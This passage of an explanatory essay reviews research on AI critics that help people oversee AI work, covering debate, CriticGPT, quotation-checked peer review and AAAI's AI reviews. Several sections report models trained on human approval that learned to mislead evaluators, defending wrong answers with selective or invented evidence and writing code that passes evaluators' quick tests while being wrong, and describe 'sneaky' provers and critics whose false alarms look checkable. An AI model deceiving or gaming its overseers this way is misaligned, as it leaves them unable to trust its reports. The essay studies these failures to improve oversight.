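In a more recent experiment, the judges could see all the work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker AI models to decide whether a stronger model had solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw either the solver's defence of its answer alone, or that defence and the opinion of a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the solver. In three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic substantially improved the judge's decisions. The judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critics had given it specific reasons to disagree, such as an input on which the program would fail.

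In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less after reading a critique. The judge deferred to the critic, taking its disagreement as evidence instead of testing it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't say for certain that these conditions explain why the results varied, and human judges may behave differently.

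They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds made no measurable difference. So an opponent seems to matter most when the judge can't see the source. One critique that points to specific evidence may be enough if the judge can see the work and is willing to check it.

### Quotations that refute a critique

A quotation can also show that a critique is wrong. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of papers accepted by NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. They split the reviews into separate claims, and for 101 papers an AI model checked each claim against the paper. The model could declare a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. A program then searched the paper for the quotation and downgraded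 the verdict if it wasn't there.

In one case, a reviewer was surprised that a paper didn't mention a study of imitation learning by de Haan and colleagues. The AI model refuted this by quoting a sentence where the paper describes the study. Even someone who has never heard of imitation learning can check this refutation in seconds.

Of 5,527 concrete claims, meaning those the paper itself could settle, the model refuted 18%, upheld 34% and reached no clear verdict on 48%. The automatic search prevents the model from inventing a quotation, but it doesn't check whether the quotation answers the criticism. To test that, Liu and colleagues created 50 claims that a paper had left something out, half of them false, and the model judged 48 correctly. These were easy cases because each claim was based on one particular sentence.

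The 18% figure has a more serious problem. The model checked the final version of each paper, while the reviewers had read an earlier one. Authors may have added a missing study because a reviewer asked for it, and the addition would then count as evidence against the reviewer. This could have happened often, since about 89% of the refuted criticisms assumed that something was missing. A quotation is evidence only about the version it comes from. A reviewer's comment on code can likewise be right about one version and wrong about the next.

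The study also looked at how experienced overseers handle critiques without such evidence. At NeurIPS, an area chair reads the reviews of a paper and writes a note about the decision. The notes included 6% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27% of those raised by two, and 57% of those raised by three or more. About 5% of the issues raised by a single reviewer reached the note, whether the AI model had judged them supported by the paper or refuted by it.

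Each of these papers had two separate committees, and criticisms that both committees made were no more likely to be right than those that only one made. Counting the reviewers who made a criticism therefore doesn't seem to be a reliable shortcut for judging it. Some of the refuted criticisms may have been right about the version that the area chair saw, which would hide part of any real difference. Even so, these results give little sign that area chairs, who are experts, separated right criticisms from wrong ones. A relevant quotation beside each criticism would give them a quick way to check it, though Liu and colleagues did not test whether area chairs would use the quotations.

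### Bug reports and steps to reproduce

Software developers have long asked for bug reports that include evidence. For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed developers and users of three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. Most developers said they were helped by steps to reproduce the problem, test cases, and stack traces, which are printouts of what the program was doing when it failed. These three were also the hardest for users to provide.

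Steps to reproduce are a witness in Marro and colleagues' sense. A bug report might say, "Open a new document, paste in a table, and press undo twice. The program closes." Someone who knows nothing about the code can follow the steps and see whether the program closes. If the program stays open, the report is often left unresolved rather than rejected, because the problem may occur only with a certain version of the program or kind of computer. The report should therefore name both.

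Requiring steps to reproduce would save a project's developers time, but the project would lose some genuine reports from users who saw a failure once and couldn't make it happen again. AI critics change this trade-off because they can write and run a test themselves. But curl's maintainers have found that better reports can take longer to assess.

Better evidence leads to more work, probably because a witness, such as a failing test, shows only that a fault exists. Once a test has shown that curl misbehaves, the maintainers still have to work out whether an attacker could exploit the fault, which versions contain it, and how to repair it without breaking something else. A good witness makes the first check easier, but it also means that more critiques reach these later steps.

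### True evidence for a misleading critique

A witness can pass every automatic check and still lead the overseer to the wrong decision. Suppose an engineer's report on a water pump contains this passage:

> In the first trial, the pump failed in four of ten runs. We then found a leaking valve in the test equipment. After replacing it, we saw no failures in fifty runs.

A critic who wants to stop the project quotes "the pump failed in four of ten runs". The quotation is accurate and eight words long, so it would satisfy Liu and colleagues' program. An overseer who reads the next two sentences will see that it is misleading. A tool could help by showing each quotation where it appears in the source, as in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment. But if the explanation about the valve came twenty pages later, somebody would still have to point it out.

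*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that an oversight procedure can require every statement to be accurate, and even lead to the right verdict, without controlling what else the overseer takes away from the exchange. How a critic frames true evidence can shape how a person interprets it. In the pump example, an overseer might correctly conclude that the first trial went badly and still form an unfair impression of the pump.

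Tests have a similar weakness, because a test can demand the wrong thing. Here is another test of the function that should open only files inside "/safedir":

```python
def test_refuses_dots():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe("/safedir/a/../b")
```

The test fails, just like the valid test with "/safedir2/x". But the path goes into folder "a", comes back out and ends at "/safedir/b", which is inside the permitted folder, so the function correctly allows it. The critic has tested whether the function refuses every path containing "..", which nobody asked for.

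Running a test again can't reveal that it checks for the wrong behavior. Marro and colleagues point out the same problem in formal verification, where a computer checks a proof that a program or solution meets a written specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. To find the mistake, the overseer has to compare the test with the original request. If the critic adds a sentence such as "This test assumes that the function should refuse /safedir/a/../b, which leads to /safedir/b," a non-programmer can compare that assumption with the request without reading the code.

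In other cases the fault is real but unimportant. The scanning service that emailed the curl project rated nearly all its own findings as low severity. Marro and colleagues' judges reject a critique if it is technically correct but concerns only a very minor issue, so their verdict combines correctness and importance. Liu and colleagues instead tell their AI model to ignore whether a criticism is important or fair. Judging correctness and importance separately is clearer for an overseer, because the evidence for each is different.

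Giving one verdict on a critique that makes several claims can also cause confusion. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, judges upheld a critique if it correctly identified at least one important error, even if the critic was wrong on other points. That is reasonable when the aim is to decide whether an answer is correct, but an overseer who is about to change something needs a separate verdict on each point. Otherwise, they may accept a false claim because it came with a true one. The judges also rejected critiques that alleged the wrong fault in a faulty answer, so a rejected critique doesn't show that the answer is correct.

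### Faults without a short witness

Some complaints can't be proved with a short piece of evidence. If a reviewer says that a paper never explains how the authors chose their sample, no quotation can prove it, because the explanation could be elsewhere in the paper. But a single quotation can prove the reviewer wrong. The reverse is true of "/safedir2/x", where a single example can prove the critic right but not wrong.

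Liu and colleagues required their AI model to list at least three terms it had looked for, including synonyms and abbreviations, before it could uphold a claim that something was missing. A reader can repeat the search or try another term. This is weaker evidence than a counterexample, since the text may use a word that nobody tried, but it is much better than a bare assertion.

The overseer can also ask the author where the explanation is. If it exists, the author can usually find it quickly, and the overseer can check the passage. If the author can't find it, that is good evidence that the critic was right, because the author knows the text and has a motive to find the passage.

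Complaints about poor design are harder to back with evidence. Suppose a critic says that an online shop's payment code is badly organised. No input makes the program fail, and there may be no particular line to quote. The critic can still write "Adding a new payment method means editing these nine files" and list them. A programmer can confirm the list, and a non-expert can at least count the files and ask a colleague about them. The list supports the complaint but doesn't settle it, because whether nine is too many depends on how often the shop adds payment methods and how much work a reorganisation would take.

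Marro and colleagues accept that their framework isn't suited to subjective judgments, and they tested it only on mathematics. Even questions with a definite answer can be hard to settle with a short piece of evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the mistaken decisions in debates involved a correct answer that was difficult to support with quotations, even though a short story contained all the information the judges needed.

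An overseer who acts only on critiques that include evidence, such as a quotation, counterexample or failing test, will tend to repair faults that are easy to demonstrate and leave the others alone, however serious they are. This policy is reasonable when an unreliable critic submits many reports. But when a decision depends on the overall design, the overseer would do better to treat a complaint without evidence as unresolved and pay an expert to investigate it.

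## AI critics as help for human evaluators, and what training does to their critiques

An AI developer that needs ratings for many thousands of answers can't pay an expert to investigate each one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI critic could help ordinary raters instead. They trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries.

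Paid labellers then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight distinct criticisms from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were, and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

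With the model's help, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Working alone, they criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticised 78% and the average fell to 4.9. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but labellers also found more serious flaws.

Saunders and colleagues point out that this could also happen if labellers were accepting bad criticisms, so they asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge the criticisms of their misleading summaries. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, while the share of valid criticisms was almost the same, at 71% and 73%.

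Labellers wrote more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose. The reported figures imply that help added about 0.34 valid criticisms per summary (0.62 to 0.96) and 0.16 invalid ones (0.23 to 0.39). That is a good trade if false alarms take little effort to check. The planted flaws make this result much better evidence than an acceptance rate.

All the criticisms in the experiment were short pieces of prose, so it didn't compare formats. Some were easy to check. In one example from the project, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the setting is a video game. A labeller can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

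Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can sometimes tell that an answer is poor without being able to name the flaw. In later work at OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues found cases of the opposite, using separate detectors trained only to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, written critiques still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a written critique may omit something the model could have detected, but a bare verdict from the model wouldn't reliably catch what the critique missed.

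### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024, applied the same idea to code written by ChatGPT. It produced a list of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to compare critiques, trained a reward model to predict their ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

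The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique they wrote, and they could run the code and look things up. Even so, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely have beaten the AI, but that these contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

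Most of the training data came from code in which contractors had planted bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Raters then scored critiques on whether they mentioned the known bug, missed anything serious, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and gave each critique an overall rating. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time.

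Attaching comments to quoted passages didn't separate important comments from unimportant ones. In CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function, a quoted line appeared above both the correct comment about look-alike folder names and a complaint that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of some issues in this example.

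### Longer critiques and invented faults

McAleese and colleagues also used a search procedure to control how long the critiques were:

1. Make CriticGPT start by quoting a passage, and generate four versions of the critique.
2. Keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. Make CriticGPT add another quoted passage and comment to each, again in four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
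4. Choose the best of the resulting 28 critiques by this score:

```
score = predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages
```

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while a longer one quotes four and has a predicted rating of 0.6. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.8 to 1.6.

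Raising the bonus increased the average number of quoted passages from two to five. The longer critiques missed fewer serious faults but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could choose a point on this trade-off, but they didn't know which point would lead to the best ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

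A critique's average precision can hide how often the extra comments are wrong. Suppose 80% of the comments are right in a critique with two comments, and 60% in a critique with five. The longer critique contains 3 correct comments on average instead of 1.6, so only 1.4 of the 3 added comments are right, or 47%. In the earlier example of a paragraph that takes 15 minutes to check, a comment with a 47% chance of being right is worth showing if a false alarm wastes 10 minutes (a break-even point of 36%), but not if it does as much harm as losing an hour (63%).

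People working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between finding serious problems and avoiding false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. Contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques covered more of the serious problems than those by unaided contractors, and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They still had more of these than critiques by people alone, so the contractors missed some of CriticGPT's false alarms.

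Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about the same as for CriticGPT alone (63%). Removing false alarms therefore doesn't seem to have raised the overall ratings much. If that is generally true, training a critic on overall ratings only weakly discourages false alarms.

In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI reviewer both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs. They describe CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

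False alarms and missed faults both matter when developers use critiques to train other models. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained people criticised AI-written video captions, and an AI model then revised the captions. Models trained on this material performed better when the critiques were more precise, more complete and clearer about how to fix each problem. Because the critics were people, the study doesn't show how to get such critiques from an AI.

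### Rating critiques without an answer key

Contractors comparing two critiques of a poorly rated answer from ChatGPT's ordinary training data often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings were the reason.

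These results suggest that experienced programmers struggle to judge free-form critiques consistently. A description of the bug makes judging easier because the rater only has to check whether the critique matches it, but an overseer who had such a description wouldn't need the critic. The favourable ratings of CriticGPT therefore come from an easier task than the one an overseer faces, and a non-expert would probably find the overseer's task even harder. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a mistaken description could lead raters to agree on the wrong critique.

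Another test shows the problem of not having an answer key. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique revealed a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. CriticGPT probably found real faults that people had missed. But some contractors may simply have believed the critiques, and the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

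McAleese and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final decisions in one experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and an AI critique of each solution didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic, an early version, couldn't find the bugs. The contractors also couldn't run code, so even a good counterexample would have been slow to check.

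### Answers trained to win approval

If raters can't reliably tell right from wrong, training on their approval may reward whatever looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on answers rather than critiques in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024). OpenAI also used RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train CriticGPT.

In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. They gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and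 could run their own tests.

| Measure | Reading, rewards based on similar arguments | Reading, rewards based on chatbot ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in people's approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

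The training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first reading experiment, people did worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

The programming result is especially relevant to critiques that include tests. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators thought of. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code was harder to read. The evaluators could run a test as easily as before, but passing it was weaker evidence that the program was correct.

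A stricter reward that required programs to pass all the tests would presumably have caused less of this. The evaluators also had tight time limits, and the models were far weaker than current ones. A critic trained with the same kind of reward might behave differently, but it would have a similar incentive to produce whatever passes a short check.

### Solutions trained for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to produce work that people could check more easily. They used primary-school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

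The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. They told the main model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" on each problem, and rewarded it for convincing the checker with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new checker on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it could learn to reject the sneaky ones.

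The rule below shows the rewards in the helpful role, with invented scores. The checker's score is relative to the average for that problem.

| Solution | Checker's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Unconvincing, whether correct or wrong | −0.3 | −1 |

A reward for convincing the checker, with no regard for correctness, would treat the first two solutions alike.

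Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check them as easily as the original model's solutions, and more of them were correct. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and suggest that having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers might reduce it.

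The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. In a separate experiment, rewarding the model only for convincing the checker did not significantly change people's accuracy. Both results come from pilot studies that the researchers say had design flaws. Training worked with a checker that had used about a thousandth of the main model's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller checker and produced solutions that were hard to follow with one as large as the main model.

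These findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' results. Kirchner and colleagues based the reward on whether the solution was correct, so a convincing mistake in the helpful role lowered the model's reward. Wen and colleagues based their rewards on imitations of human approval. The maths problems that Kirchner and colleagues used were also easy, and each had a single answer that a program could check.

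A developer could train critics in a similar way on work with planted faults. A helpful critic would earn rewards for true complaints that a weak checker accepts, and a sneaky critic would earn them for false alarms. This training could also have a legibility tax, because the helpful critic might stop reporting real faults that are hard to demonstrate.

### Why OpenAI uses separate reviewers for training and for people

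Developers can also limit the problem by using separate reviewers to train a model and to advise people. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the two jobs require different designs. During training, an automated reviewer can have extra information about what the code should do. A reviewer that helps people often has to infer this from an incomplete description, and it needs to avoid sounding certain about what a developer intended.

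They also warn that a code-writing model might learn to please the reviewer that scores it. Its code could become overly cautious or stylised, and a single reviewer used both to score the model and to help people might then serve people badly. OpenAI therefore trains the human-facing reviewer as a separate task.

This separation has limits because OpenAI's code writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that the model had learned to get around its own checks by comparing how often the reviewer found useful problems in AI-written and human-written code, and the rates were similar. But this comparison can't reveal faults that both the reviewer and the programmer miss. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, the share of known faults it found fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written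 code.

Separate reviewers wouldn't prevent the problem Wen and colleagues found either. If a developer trained the human-facing reviewer on which comments people accept, that reviewer could still learn to write convincing false alarms.

### AI reviews at a large conference

In researchers' ratings, AI peer reviews show much the same strengths and weaknesses as CriticGPT's critiques. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews.

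Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 voluntary questionnaires about individual reviews, rating their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The differences below are between the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
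| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more errors of their own. In written comments, they complained that the reviews were too long, dwelt on minor issues and judged a paper's overall importance poorly. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. Everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and the people who chose to respond may not have been typical.

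A separate test used 783 papers with planted errors. The AI system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. Another AI model judged whether each review had caught the error. The test measured recall but not false alarms, so a system that listed every possible complaint would have scored well.

The test also showed that a system can lose useful criticisms when it turns its findings into a readable review. The stage that looked for errors about a paper's significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. The system's self-critique stage, which looks for unsupported claims, might have removed some correct criticisms along with wrong ones.

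Of the reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This is mildly reassuring about whether people defer to the AI, but they may not notice when a review has influenced them. We also can't tell from the survey whether the changes were improvements.

### Four people who read the same critique

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked four reviewers to evaluate a paper by checking an AI critique of it. The ICLR conference had rejected the paper in 2025, after its own reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The four new reviewers received the same ChatGPT critique, without a score, and could consult the paper if they wished. They scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

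Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the scores, pulling them towards the middle by listing many strengths and weaknesses. But the four reviewers might have given similar scores anyway, and the study had no group working without the critique for comparison. With just one paper and four reviewers, the results are only a reason to test for anchoring.

All four reviewers found the work easier than an ordinary review, and two didn't open the paper. Three thought the new process improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought the process made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased. Since nobody knew the paper's correct score, the study can't show whether the reviewers saved time by checking efficiently or by skipping checks.

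Anchoring would matter because scores that agree only because reviewers followed the same critique can look like independent confirmation. If four reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of making a serious mistake, all four will be wrong 0.16% of the time. If they all follow one critique that has a 20% chance of being wrong, all four will be wrong 20% of the time.

ChatGPT was a poor check on its own work in this study. When the researchers asked what score its critique implied, it gave an 8 and found nothing wrong with the critique, but it found at least one fault in each of the four original human reviews. Some of those faults may have been real, but the contrast is a reason to have a person or a different model check an AI critique.

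### When critics learn to look checkable

Training can't change whether a quotation appears in a document or whether a program fails on a given input, so an overseer can still check these quickly. But it can change which quotations and tests a critic chooses. A critic might learn to quote passages that look damaging out of context, or to write tests for behaviour nobody asked for. The overseer would then learn less from checks that take just as long.

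In an invented example, 60 out of 100 critiques are right. An overseer who spends two minutes checking each one accepts 57 of the right critiques and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted critiques are right. Then the developer trains the critic on what overseers accept, and its wrong critiques become more convincing.

| | Right critiques accepted | Wrong critiques accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted critiques that are right |
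|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 61 | 93% |
| After training, same accuracy | 57 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 81 | 70% |
| After training, more accurate critic | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 | 86% |

In both cases, the acceptance rate rises and checking still takes two minutes, so a company that tracked only those figures would think the critic had improved. The critic has improved in the last row, since more of its critiques are right, but the overseer accepts three times as many wrong ones as before.

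The evidence from CriticGPT is more encouraging than this example. According to the raters, it wrote substantially fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT did without the special training. The raters knew about at least one real bug in most of the training examples, so they could reward critiques for finding it. But planted bugs protect against false alarms only to the extent that they cover the errors that matter. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

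A critique with a counterexample or failing test is therefore likely to stay easy to check if the critic's reward depends on known faults, or on a careful check that the test requires the correct behaviour. It is more likely to become misleading if the reward depends on approval by people in a hurry. The search procedure's bonus for quoted passages carries a smaller version of the same risk, because quotations make a critique look easy to check whether or not its comments are right. The predicted rating in the formula limits this risk only if it penalises false comments enough.

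When developers test overseers on critiques known to be right or wrong, the wrong ones should come from the newest version of the critic, perhaps one trained to be sneaky, because overseers may already have learned to recognise the mistakes of older versions.
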